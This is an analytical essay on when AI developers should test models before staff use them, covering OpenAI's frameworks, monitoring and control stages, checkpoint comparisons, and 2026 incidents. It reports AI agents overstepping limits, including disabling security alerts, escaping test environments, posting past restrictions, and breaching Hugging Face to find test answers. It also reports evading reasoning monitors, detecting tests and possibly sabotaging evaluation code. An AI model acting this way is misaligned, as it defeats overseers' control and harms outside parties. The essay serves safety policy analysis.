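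If misuse by strangers is the main threat, developers have good reason to concentrate testing just before release. OpenAI applies this reasoning to biology in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the High threshold if it can help people with only basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before external deployment. The threshold table has no matching requirement for use by staff.

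A company can also take a model back from its employees more easily than from the public. OpenAI has built a system called Control Room that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the company's November post. A developer that has published a model's parameters cannot recall them, and one that withdraws a hosted product breaks whatever its customers have built on it. Withdrawing a model from staff has drawbacks too, but OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that it had paused internal access to a model trained for very long tasks.

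That pause also supports the best argument for early staff use, which is that it finds faults nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of the model exposed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company then wrote new evaluations based on what it had learned. If it had kept the model from staff until testing was complete, it would have relied on the tests that missed these failures.

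Real work produces situations that a test designer would struggle to invent. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a user who told an agent (a model working through a task with tools) not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system, and disabled security alerts. A tester could have written a task to see whether the model would disable alerts that got in its way, but probably not one in which it disabled them because it was too obedient.

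Assessing every version that employees use would also take up testers' time and delay programmers' access to new versions. Suppose the invented developer gives its programmers a new checkpoint every two weeks between 13 April and 12 June, five in all. If each needs a two-week assessment first, the testers have 70 days of work to fit into 60, and the programmers always have a version that is at least two weeks out of date. The testers would have less time for checkpoints C and D, which are much closer to what millions of people will use.

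These arguments are strong when the concern is people misusing the model. They are weaker when the model itself does the damage, because a well-intentioned employee can still give a dangerous model access to the company's systems.

### The case for assessing a model before staff use it

METR and Apollo Research argued in 2025 that a model can be dangerous before it is deployed publicly. METR pointed to theft, misuse by insiders and harmful actions by the model itself. Apollo was especially concerned that a company could use its models to speed up AI research where outsiders couldn't see it.

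The argument became less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had escaped their test environments. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, comparing this to a new aeroplane falling out of the sky on a test flight and hitting "people who weren't even passengers". The comparison supports both sides. Manufacturers need test flights because they learn things from them that they couldn't learn on the ground, but engineers inspect an aeroplane before its first flight as well as before it carries passengers.

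Counting employees also understates how much a model does inside a company. If 500 programmers at a hypothetical company each ran 20 agents, and each agent produced 200 outputs a day, the model would produce two million outputs a day. If 0.01% of those outputs were attempts to get round a restriction, a rate just above what Anthropic found when it monitored Opus 5, there would be 200 attempts a day. Most would probably be harmless, but someone would still have to catch any harmful ones.

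The agents may also have access that no customer would get. Once OpenAI's employees use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this step as a major change in risk, because the model's actions now directly affect the systems the company uses to develop and run its products.

One of those products is the next model. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed that it had increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months, and Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code. A model with that much influence over a company's software could hide an unfavourable result or steer researchers towards unproductive work. Even without a malicious goal, a model trying too hard to finish its task might weaken a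 check that kept getting in the way.

In the system card for GPT-6.2, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI describes how a model could alter evaluation code or results, produce unsuitable training data, or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. It warns that such contributions "may look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm" but could still compromise the safety measures for later models. The card also covers research agents that obtain credentials or copies of model parameters.

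This creates a problem for a company that assesses its models only at release. Suppose the invented developer's programmers ask checkpoint B to tidy up the software that scores the biology tests, and B introduces an error that makes the software mark some correct answers as wrong. In June the developer tests a non-refusing variant of checkpoint D, which should score 63%, and the software reports 52%. The developer underestimates the model's ability, even though it tested the right version at the right time, because it had let an unassessed model work on the scoring software.

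Withdrawing B would not repair the scoring software. The 35-second limit applies to output that the model has yet to produce, and it starts only after somebody has noticed a problem and given the order. In a training incident in September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes, but the work ran for hours before the company stopped it. A subtle error in research code could last much longer, since researchers often don't know what the correct result of an experiment should be.

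Comparing 500 employees with ten million customers by number alone understates the risk from insiders, because each insider can do more than a customer can. Researchers often work with helpful-only variants, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests, and a malicious employee might not have to get past the refusals and filters that a malicious customer would face.

Stolen parameters can do harm even if the developer never releases the model, which is a good reason not to treat release as the start of the danger. But a thief could copy checkpoint A on 13 March, a month before any programmer uses B, and an assessment on 13 April would come too late. Staff use makes theft easier if it puts the parameters on more machines or lets more people reach them, but the danger of theft is mainly a reason for tight security and repeated tests throughout training. The argument for testing when staff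 use begins depends more on what the model can do with its new access.

The pause at OpenAI shows that a company's usual tests can miss something important, so advocates of early assessment still have to account for what companies learn from staff use. They can sensibly reply that a company should both test a model and learn from staff use, starting with a short test and limited access. The invented developer could spend a few days checking B's hacking ability and its behaviour around restrictions, then let 20 programmers use B without giving it passwords to anything important. If that went well, the developer could extend access to the other 480. This would take far less time than five two-week assessments.

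The company would learn something from the first 20, but monitoring them couldn't replace the tests. OpenAI acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that safeguards which block dangerous actions also prevent the company from seeing what the model would have done without them. Employees also use models differently from other people, so a model that behaves well for AI researchers might behave differently for an accountant or a criminal.

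### What OpenAI's rules require before staff use

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers some models that never leave the company. Under section 3.2, it applies to agentic systems, including "significant agents deployed only internally", if they represent a substantial increase in the capability frontier. If only employees will use an agent, the automated tests "before deployment" can only mean tests before internal deployment, so OpenAI should run them before its staff start using the agent.

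The rule is less clear for a model that OpenAI intends to release. The rule covers such a model because it will go to customers, so the company could reasonably treat the release as the deployment that the tests must precede. On that reading, the invented developer would have to test an agent meant only for internal use by 13 April, but could wait until June to test checkpoint B. However, B might also count as a significant agent, and the April deadline would then apply.

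The developer would have to decide whether it does. "Significant" could refer to how many people use an agent, how much access it has or how capable it is. A "substantial increase" also depends on the baseline. If staff already use an unreleased agent, a slightly better one may be a small advance over that agent but a huge advance over anything the public has. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases, so the decision stays within the company.

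Once a model reaches High, the safeguards depend on the field. The table shows what OpenAI lists beside each High threshold.

| Field | Security against theft | Before external deployment | Before internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Required | Safeguards against misuse | None listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment, if deployment is "large-scale" |
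| AI self-improvement | Required | None listed | None listed |

Safeguards against misalignment are meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions, whoever is using it. Their place in the cybersecurity row makes sense because a model that can break into computers might also break out of the systems OpenAI uses to contain and monitor it. OpenAI lists this among the dangers at High, and adds that such a model could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk.

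The self-improvement row is harder to understand. OpenAI's High threshold here is an effect equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. A model can have that effect only if the researchers use it, yet OpenAI lists only security controls at this level. It treats High mainly as a sign that it should have made progress on the protections it will need at Critical.

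Another part of the framework partly remedies this. OpenAI lists "long-range autonomy" as a subject for further research, meaning the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction. It plans to require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model with this ability is also High or Critical in any of the three fields. It is postponing decisions about milestones for internal deployment until it understands the ability better.

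OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.2 Astra was stricter than the self-improvement row requires. The company rated the model High for self-improvement and said it had expanded its misalignment monitoring and strengthened containment for internal training and evaluation. It called Astra the first model at that level that it was deploying externally, which leaves open whether its staff had already been using another one.

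"Large-scale" is at least as open to interpretation by a company as "significant". Suppose checkpoint B is High in cybersecurity, and the developer gives it to 20 programmers in April, 100 in May and all 500 in June. The developer could say the deployment became large-scale only in June, because most of its programmers didn't have the model until then. An outsider might say April, if each of the 20 was running hundreds of agents with access to the company's source code. The clause doesn't specify whether to measure scale by people, agents, computation or access.

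A company can also interpret the clause more narrowly, in light of the risk it is meant to address. OpenAI describes the danger to its own safeguards as arising from High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but it doesn't repeat that condition in the list of required safeguards. A company could argue that it isn't required to have misalignment safeguards for a model that is skilled at hacking but can't work on its own for long. A critic could answer that the requirement is written without the condition and so applies without it. The wording favors the critic, but the company's reading is somewhat consistent with the clause's purpose.

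A more basic problem is that the duty to add misalignment safeguards depends on a High rating, and the developer can't rate a model it hasn't tested or otherwise judged. If it waits until June to test B's successors for hacking ability, it may find that it should have had these safeguards since April. The clause therefore works only if someone makes at least a provisional judgment before staff use expands. OpenAI could solve this by treating a model as High until tests show otherwise. It says it has done something close to this when it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

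Much of this uncertainty disappears at the Critical level. OpenAI requires safeguards during development whatever its plans for deployment, and says it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Both GPT-6.2 models are Critical in cybersecurity, so the company can no longer justify a lack of safeguards by saying that only its staff have access. But the exemption would still matter for a future model that had modest hacking skills and was High in self-improvement, because it would fall under the row with no listed safeguards for internal use.

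OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework adds little before that point. OpenAI extends its risk process to internal models only "in some cases", which it doesn't specify, and only for risks that come from a model evading oversight. That could cover a model that disabled its monitors, but probably not an employee who used a helpful-only variant to plan an attack, unless the model also evaded oversight.

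This is narrower than the framework's definition of systemic risk, which includes serious harm from a model's development, storage or use. OpenAI has also described the kind of model that worries people who want early assessments. In the second of its three tiers for loss of control, a model can plant software flaws that survive expert review, and can find and exploit gaps in monitoring if it has an incentive to. But the company calls these tiers exploratory, except for self-improvement, and says that a model with acceptable risks may be approved for internal use "where applicable".

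### Other companies and the law

In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety-case reviews, which it had previously carried out before external launches, to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for advanced AI research. This covers, at least on paper, what OpenAI's self-improvement row leaves out. But Google, like OpenAI, uses the term "large-scale" and can decide for itself when a deployment meets that description.

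Meta relies more on evaluations of finished or nearly finished models. That timing suits a company mainly concerned about release. With the same timing, the invented developer's programmers would be using an unassessed model for most of April and May, unless the developer had a separate rule for staff.

Anthropic has come closest to rejecting the idea that release is what makes a model dangerous, as its spokesperson's remark to Axios suggests. It reviews models before deploying them internally, and it also monitored Opus 5. Monitoring provides a different kind of evidence from a review because it begins after employees have access. A company that does both can check whether the model it approved behaves as the reviewers expected.

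State laws leave most of this to the companies. Transformer reports that California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to review their safeguards when deciding to use a frontier model "extensively internally", but set no minimum standard for the review. The largest developers must also report to California on the risks of internal use, usually every three months, but the public can't read these reports. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI on different grounds, claiming that developing advanced models without necessary safeguards was a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

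### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI now does more before its staff use a model than either of its frameworks clearly requires. In its post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI describes safety reviews that a model must pass to move from research to internal deployment and then to external deployment. The reviews cover both the model and its safeguards. The table is based on the account in 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | What the model can reach | Main protections |
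|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | No live internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for ordinary work | Internet, Slack, source code, internal infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Individuals and organisations | A much wider range of tasks and settings | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

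Alignment here means training the model to behave as its developer intends, and classifiers are filters that block dangerous requests or actions. OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it relies on isolation. Employees can't do much ordinary work with an isolated model, so the second stage depends more on the model's own behaviour.

Before a model leaves isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily a monitor can detect its misbehaviour. A model that states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting round a security restriction. Others replay records of past work in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to see how the new model tends to behave in the same situations.

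OpenAI also applies the public version's classifiers, set up in the same way, to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Employees who use Codex normally have to run Auto-Review, a tool that refers actions that look dangerous back to the user. The company monitors all use of its frontier models at this stage, especially for attempts to copy data out of the company or send secrets to an unauthorised destination.

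In the invented case, these rules would make 13 April a binding deadline. The developer would have to show that B behaved acceptably on old programming tasks before its staff gave it new ones. The duty wouldn't depend on whether B was High in cybersecurity or whether 20 programmers counted as a large-scale deployment, which is a considerable improvement on the framework.

The tests listed for this step mainly measure how the model behaves, but a company also needs to know how much damage the model could do if it behaved badly. The classifiers make a missing biology test matter less, because they are in place whatever the model would have scored. They offer less protection against a model that quietly damages research code. For that, the company relies on its alignment tests and monitors, and it could more easily decide how much to trust them if it knew how good the model was at evading them.

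Both give some reason for concern. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and that it showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects that such monitoring will soon have little value where it matters most, but he accepts that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

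In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what an evaluation was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in practice, so the results were still useful for choosing between models. This is mildly reassuring about one behaviour, because a model that recognises a test could instead behave well only until the test is over. It doesn't rule out a model that hides something more serious.

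OpenAI's dividing line also differs from the ordinary idea of putting a model to work. The first review takes place when the model leaves isolation, and people may already have used it heavily by then. OpenAI justified its strict controls on research by pointing out that research sometimes uses larger arrangements of agents than any public product, such as when 10,000 agents made a serious attempt at the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Before the review, OpenAI manages the risk by cutting the model off from the internet and monitoring it.

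That is a reasonable answer if the isolation holds. A model in a sealed environment can't send secrets to a stranger, but it can still produce misleading research that people rely on outside it. If a company's models have already escaped from isolation, testing capabilities before a run with 10,000 agents seems at least as useful as testing them before giving 20 programmers a better assistant.

The arrangement also needs a rule for replacement models. If a review is required only when a model enters the second stage, the developer could approve B on 13 April and then give its programmers four newer checkpoints without another review until release. Repeating the Codex tests for each checkpoint would take little work, since it mostly means running the same records through a new model. The developer could save a fuller review for a large rise in the scores or a new kind of access, such as permission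 to change the company's security settings.

These measures may slow OpenAI down. The company accepts that its broader demand for evidence of good behaviour throughout training will delay its releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the same post. A rival that let its staff use new models immediately might gain a few weeks, and the advantage could grow if those models were helping to build the next ones. A company under that pressure has a reason to make its reviews quick, and at OpenAI the Safety Advisory Group doesn't have to check those reviews.

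Apollo Research, an outside assessor, will soon be able to test part of OpenAI's account. Under the agreement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will examine four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and one of its two public reports will cover internal deployment. Apollo will study models that employees have already used. It could tell the public whether OpenAI's reviews had missed something, but OpenAI will still decide whether to give staff the next checkpoint.

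## How much models change between testing and release

Which checkpoint the testers had matters only if models change appreciably late in development. Little public evidence shows how much they change, because developers seldom give two versions of a model the same test and publish both results. The best recent comparison comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute when it tested o1. In spring 2026 it gave two checkpoints of one Anthropic model the same simulated cyberattack to carry out, and the newer checkpoint succeeded twice as often.

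### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to the partners in Project Glasswing, an effort to find and fix flaws in important software. AISI's simulated attack, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from scouting a company's network to taking control of all of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment and which the earlier checkpoint had failed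 to complete.

Ten attempts are very few. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, takes the nine successes in 20 attempts as given and asks how often chance alone would divide them at least as unevenly as 3 and 6. The probability that exactly *k* of the nine fall to the earlier checkpoint is

C(10, *k*) × C(10, 9 − *k*) / C(20, 9)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For *k* = 3 this is 25,200 / 167,960, or 15%. Adding the more lopsided splits gives 18.5%, and counting those that favour the earlier checkpoint doubles the figure to 37%.

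The table shows the results of the same test for Cooling Tower, assuming the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts at it. The last row combines the evidence from both simulations, but compares the checkpoints only within each simulation.

| Simulation | Earlier checkpoint | Newer checkpoint | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.37 |
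| Cooling Tower | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.21 |
| Both | 3 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.07 |

Neither result is convincing alone, though together they are suggestive. The test also doesn't show that the checkpoints were equally good. A rough 95% interval for the difference on The Last Ones runs from 12 points in favour of the earlier checkpoint to 72 points in favour of the newer one.

If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 49 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, so these attempts could use almost ten billion tokens in total. Detecting a true difference of ten percentage points would take more than 350 attempts with each checkpoint. Comparing the number of steps completed would take fewer attempts,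 because it distinguishes an attempt that fails at step 31 from one that fails at step 5.

A change in the test could also explain the gap. AISI used the same limit of 100 million tokens both times and mentioned no change in tools or instructions, though it didn't say whether everything else was the same. It attributed the stronger results to the checkpoint and warned that later iterations of one model can meaningfully change estimates of what frontier AI can do.

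### Which Mythos Preview the partners received

AISI, a government institute, described its first round as pre-deployment testing but did not say in its April post which checkpoint it had tested. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes an "early" internal checkpoint from a much stronger "April" version that went to the Glasswing partners. Epoch says the newer checkpoint in AISI's tests was the April version. If so, AISI tested one version before release and published the results after release, when the partners already had a stronger one.

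The mix-up affected the public debate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and sceptics cited its similar scores on several benchmarks as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch found that some of those comparisons had used the early checkpoint, which did score close to GPT-5.5 but wasn't the version the partners were using.

Epoch also combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The early checkpoint was about level with GPT-5.5, so the two versions of Mythos Preview might be four months of ordinary progress apart.

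That would be a large change late in one model's development, but the estimate is imprecise. Epoch's 90% intervals overlap, at 3 to 13 months for the April version and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. The two Mythos versions were also scored on partly different tests. The score on a Microsoft cyber defence benchmark comes from the early version, while the score on ExploitBench, which measures skill at exploiting known flaws, comes from the April one. The index also includes AISI's simulations, so it doesn't independently confirm AISI's result. The April version was probably better, but nobody outside Anthropic can say by how much.

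### Released versions that did worse or behaved better

In December 2024, OpenAI showed a preview of o3, and the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. The preview scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles that the foundation keeps semi-private. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the foundation measured lower scores: 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one.

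With 100 puzzles, the standard error of the difference between 75.7% and 53% is under seven points, so chance can't plausibly explain the 23-point gap. But the gap can't show what four months of further training did, because too much else had changed. OpenAI told the foundation that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that every setting on sale used less computation than the preview had. Unlike the released model, the preview had also trained on some of the public ARC puzzles. The case does prove that a developer can release a different model under the same name.

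In the other case, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and found more strategic deception than in any model it had studied before. It advised Anthropic not to deploy that snapshot, even internally. Anthropic published the finding in the model's system card that May. It said the snapshot was too willing to obey harmful system prompts, which many of Apollo's tests used, and that later training had greatly reduced this problem.

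If Anthropic's fix worked, the early test overstated the risk of the released model. The card did not include a second set of Apollo scores to confirm that the fix worked. A developer that justifies a release by citing a fix has an especially strong reason to repeat the test that found the fault.

In the safety-margin inequality, the gain from the remaining training, *g*, can be negative. But a developer can't assume it will be, and o3's lower score on puzzles doesn't show whether it became worse at hacking or biology.

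### What can make two scores differ

The same parameters can produce very different results, so a difference between two scores doesn't always mean that further training changed what the model can do.

Thinking time is one reason a model's scores can change between testing and release. The o3 preview scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, without any further training. AISI found a similar effect with GPT-5.5, which solved five of AISI's six longest hacking tasks every time under a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, it solved the sixth every time too. If the invented developer tests checkpoint C with a cap and customers use checkpoint D without one, the test will understate D's abilities even if the two checkpoints are identical.

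More reasoning can also change a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes Apollo's finding that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Evaluators who compare checkpoints at different settings might therefore mistake an effect of the setting for an effect of training.

Safety training can lower a score without removing the ability behind it. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experts rarely write down. Astra got 38 right (63%), below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, the score rose to 54 (90%).

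Astra withheld 16 answers that might have been right. It got 38 of the other 44 questions right, and if it had done equally well on the 16, its score would have been about 86%. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributed the very large jumps in some of its reported scores mostly to safety training, since each refusal counts as a success. More caution can look like more skill in the adjusted scores and like less skill in the raw scores. Comparing non-refusing variants of both checkpoints would avoid this problem.

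A different system prompt can matter as much as months of training. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces and counted harmful outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. It ran the tests with and without a policy that tells the model when to ask the user for approval:

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

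The policy more than halved Sol's rate but barely changed Astra's. Because the effect depends on the model, developers can't correct for a missing prompt by subtracting a fixed amount.

Better elicitation can also raise a model's score without retraining, as it did when METR changed the scaffold it used to test o1. Scores can also change when a developer corrects a mistake in the test. In September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health benchmarks, 19 days after first publishing them, because it had misconfigured the tests.

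Testers can attribute a difference to further training only after ruling out these causes. OpenAI saw one such change while training Astra. The company measures how well a model can control its written reasoning, for example by writing only in lower-case letters when asked. It prefers low scores because a model that can reshape its reasoning may be able to hide its plans from the monitors that read it. This ability rose during reinforcement learning in Astra, unlike in earlier models. By the end, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of medium-length reasoning passages, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

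OpenAI has only partly explained the change. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward the model for how its reasoning looked, and it found that the model also got better at solving problems without writing any reasoning as the change occurred. A test halfway through the run would probably have made Astra look easier to monitor than it turned out to be. Difficulty in monitoring a model is a less familiar concern than a rise in hacking skill, but it affects how far a developer can trust its safeguards during internal use.

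### A fair comparison of two checkpoints

The hypothetical developer could isolate the effects of training by giving checkpoints C and D the same questions, tools, prompts and token limits. It would use a non-refusing variant of each checkpoint to measure ability and the ordinary versions to measure behaviour. To measure the effect of a new system prompt as well, it could run both checkpoints under both the old and new prompts.

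A small test is more informative when both checkpoints answer the same questions. C got 52 of 100 biology questions right and D got 63, a rise that could be chance if they answered different questions. But suppose they answered the same 100, and both got 48 right, C alone got four, and D alone got 15. The other 81 questions don't distinguish between the checkpoints, so the comparison rests on 19. If C and D were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

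To compare rates of rare misbehaviour, the developer would need far more cases, but it could get them by replaying past tasks. OpenAI replayed 54,218 programming tasks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. Both rates are well below 1%, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer could use the same method to compare a near-final checkpoint with the released one.

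The replay comparison has limits as a safety test. OpenAI simulated the tools with another language model, and Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the replays, against 2.8% for Sol. The difference in the models' behaviour remained after excluding cases where either showed such signs. But this exclusion would miss cases where a model hid its suspicions, and two checkpoints might differ in how well they hide them.

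### How the 2026 system cards identify versions

OpenAI's cards describe versions in more detail than they did in 2024, but unevenly. The table includes results for Astra and two later or broader examples.

| Result | OpenAI's description of the version | What readers still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's deception tests of Astra | "near-final, representative version" | How much training followed |
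| Gray Swan's tests of Astra with malicious hidden instructions | "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" | Whether customers received it |
| Two tests of whether Astra respects restrictions | OpenAI built the tests after training ended | How the product behaves with all its safeguards |
| Biology tests of Astra | The model's name only | Whether the checkpoint was final |
| Older models' scores, shown for comparison | May reflect "later versions" | Which update each score describes |
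| Risk ratings for GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT | Dated 23 November | Whether every test used that version |

OpenAI uses the word "representative" to suggest that Apollo's results apply to the released model, much as "incremental" was used for o1's results. The word may well be accurate, but readers could judge for themselves if they had scores from the same short test on both checkpoints. Apollo also had only three days to test the model, with access to its written reasoning for two of them. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had so little time.

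The two tests of restrictions have a different strength, which is that OpenAI designed them after Astra had finished training. It therefore can't have trained the model on them, and the parameters it tested were probably close or identical to the released ones. OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that Astra resisted them. Such regression tests are a limited form of retesting, useful for checking whether old faults have returned.

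OpenAI keeps updating models after release, so a comparison score for GPT-5.6 Sol in a newer model's card may not describe the version OpenAI tested at Sol's launch. A reader who compares a score from the old card with one from the new card could be comparing different tests, different versions, or both.

OpenAI had a natural chance to publish such a comparison with GPT-5.6, because it issued one card for a limited preview in June 2026, kept testing during the preview, and issued another card for the wider launch in July. All three models in the family kept their ratings of High in cybersecurity and biology and below High in self-improvement. This is mildly reassuring, but each level is broad enough that a model could improve a good deal without its rating changing.

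According to the summary Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted their refusal boundaries in response. The released models therefore refuse differently from the ones that first showed the weakness, so the earlier jailbreak scores no longer describe the product. The change shouldn't affect results from non-refusing variants. Defenders of near-final testing want to allow late changes like this one.

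OpenAI has also begun to give some versions a date. According to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, a Polish report, OpenAI rated the 23 November version of GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT separately from GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which it had released the week before. It rated the ChatGPT version and Astra High in self-improvement, but not Sol, so the version number alone is evidently not enough to identify a model's rating. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists separate documents for updates to existing models, including the October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

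Anthropic says it judges the release candidate together with earlier snapshots, which would produce the paired results that are missing from public reports. In the Claude Opus 5.5 card, it notes that its evaluations left out production safeguards. This helps readers distinguish the model from the product, but it doesn't show how the model changed between checkpoints.

### How far so few pairs can be generalised

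The published cases are probably not typical. AISI drew attention to the newer Mythos Preview because it had done something no model had done before, and the o3 comparison attracted notice because the score fell so far. A tester who repeats a test on the final version and gets the same result has little to report. Small changes may therefore be the norm, as OpenAI assumed for o1, even if few are made public.

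These cases show that a pre-release test is not always a close enough guide to the released model, even when a competent government institute runs it. They are not enough to quantify the safety margin, which would require a developer to keep records of many pairs of tested and released versions, including unremarkable ones.

Companies already have some of that record. OpenAI ran automated tests throughout the training of o3 and o4-mini. It now also tracks flags for misaligned behaviour from step to step during reinforcement learning, and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. Publishing the near-final and final scores side by side would reveal little about how it trains its models.

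Even a good record of past changes would support only a cautious margin at first. Suppose the hypothetical developer had compared near-final and final checkpoints of 20 earlier models and never seen a gain of more than ten points. The true chance of a larger gain could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To bring that limit below 5%, the developer would need 59 such pairs without an exception, and the next model would have to resemble the earlier ones. A new training method, like the one behind o1's reasoning, could make the record a poor guide.

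## Harm before release, and what had been assessed by then

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and most of the damage came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Always testing the exact version it released would therefore not have protected Hugging Face. Other unreleased models caused trouble that year during training or while employees were using them. The developers have disclosed only part of what they had checked beforehand.

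### A long-horizon model used by staff

On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that it had paused staff use of its long-horizon model, which was trained for very long tasks, and later restored access with more monitoring. In May it had announced that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

The model's best-documented failure occurred in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to report results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. When the model found an improvement, it followed the contest's instructions and got past restrictions that should have kept it from posting publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's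 Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing on the same contest.

This seems to have harmed nobody outside OpenAI, and it gave the contestants a useful idea. But OpenAI lost control of unpublished research, and the same behaviour would have been far more serious if the model had posted private data.

OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations missed these failures, but the company doesn't say which evaluations it had run before employees got the model. The model may have passed a relevant test, or there may not have been one. Earlier models gave up trying to get past the restrictions, but this one succeeded after about an hour, so a test that stopped after half an hour would have found nothing wrong.

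Longer tests would probably have helped. OpenAI wrote new evaluations during the pause and found that improving the model's results on them also made the model safer in real use. It then replayed a few of the earlier cases with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be minor, including an unsuccessful attempt to get into other employees' computing resources for no good reason. Replays don't always reproduce the original behaviour, so this is modest evidence. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the first few weeks after it restored access.

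Testing earlier would also have been risky, because the model posted on GitHub during an internal evaluation. If OpenAI had run that evaluation under the same restrictions before any employee used the model, the model might have published the same post a little sooner.

The public learned of this at least ten weeks later, according to Transformer. Staff were already using the model again by then.

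### The breach of Hugging Face

The harm in July came from a test in which OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. OpenAI ran the models without the blocks that customers' versions have, so that refusals wouldn't hide their ability. The agents attacked Hugging Face in search of the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, though agents running on Sol also took part.

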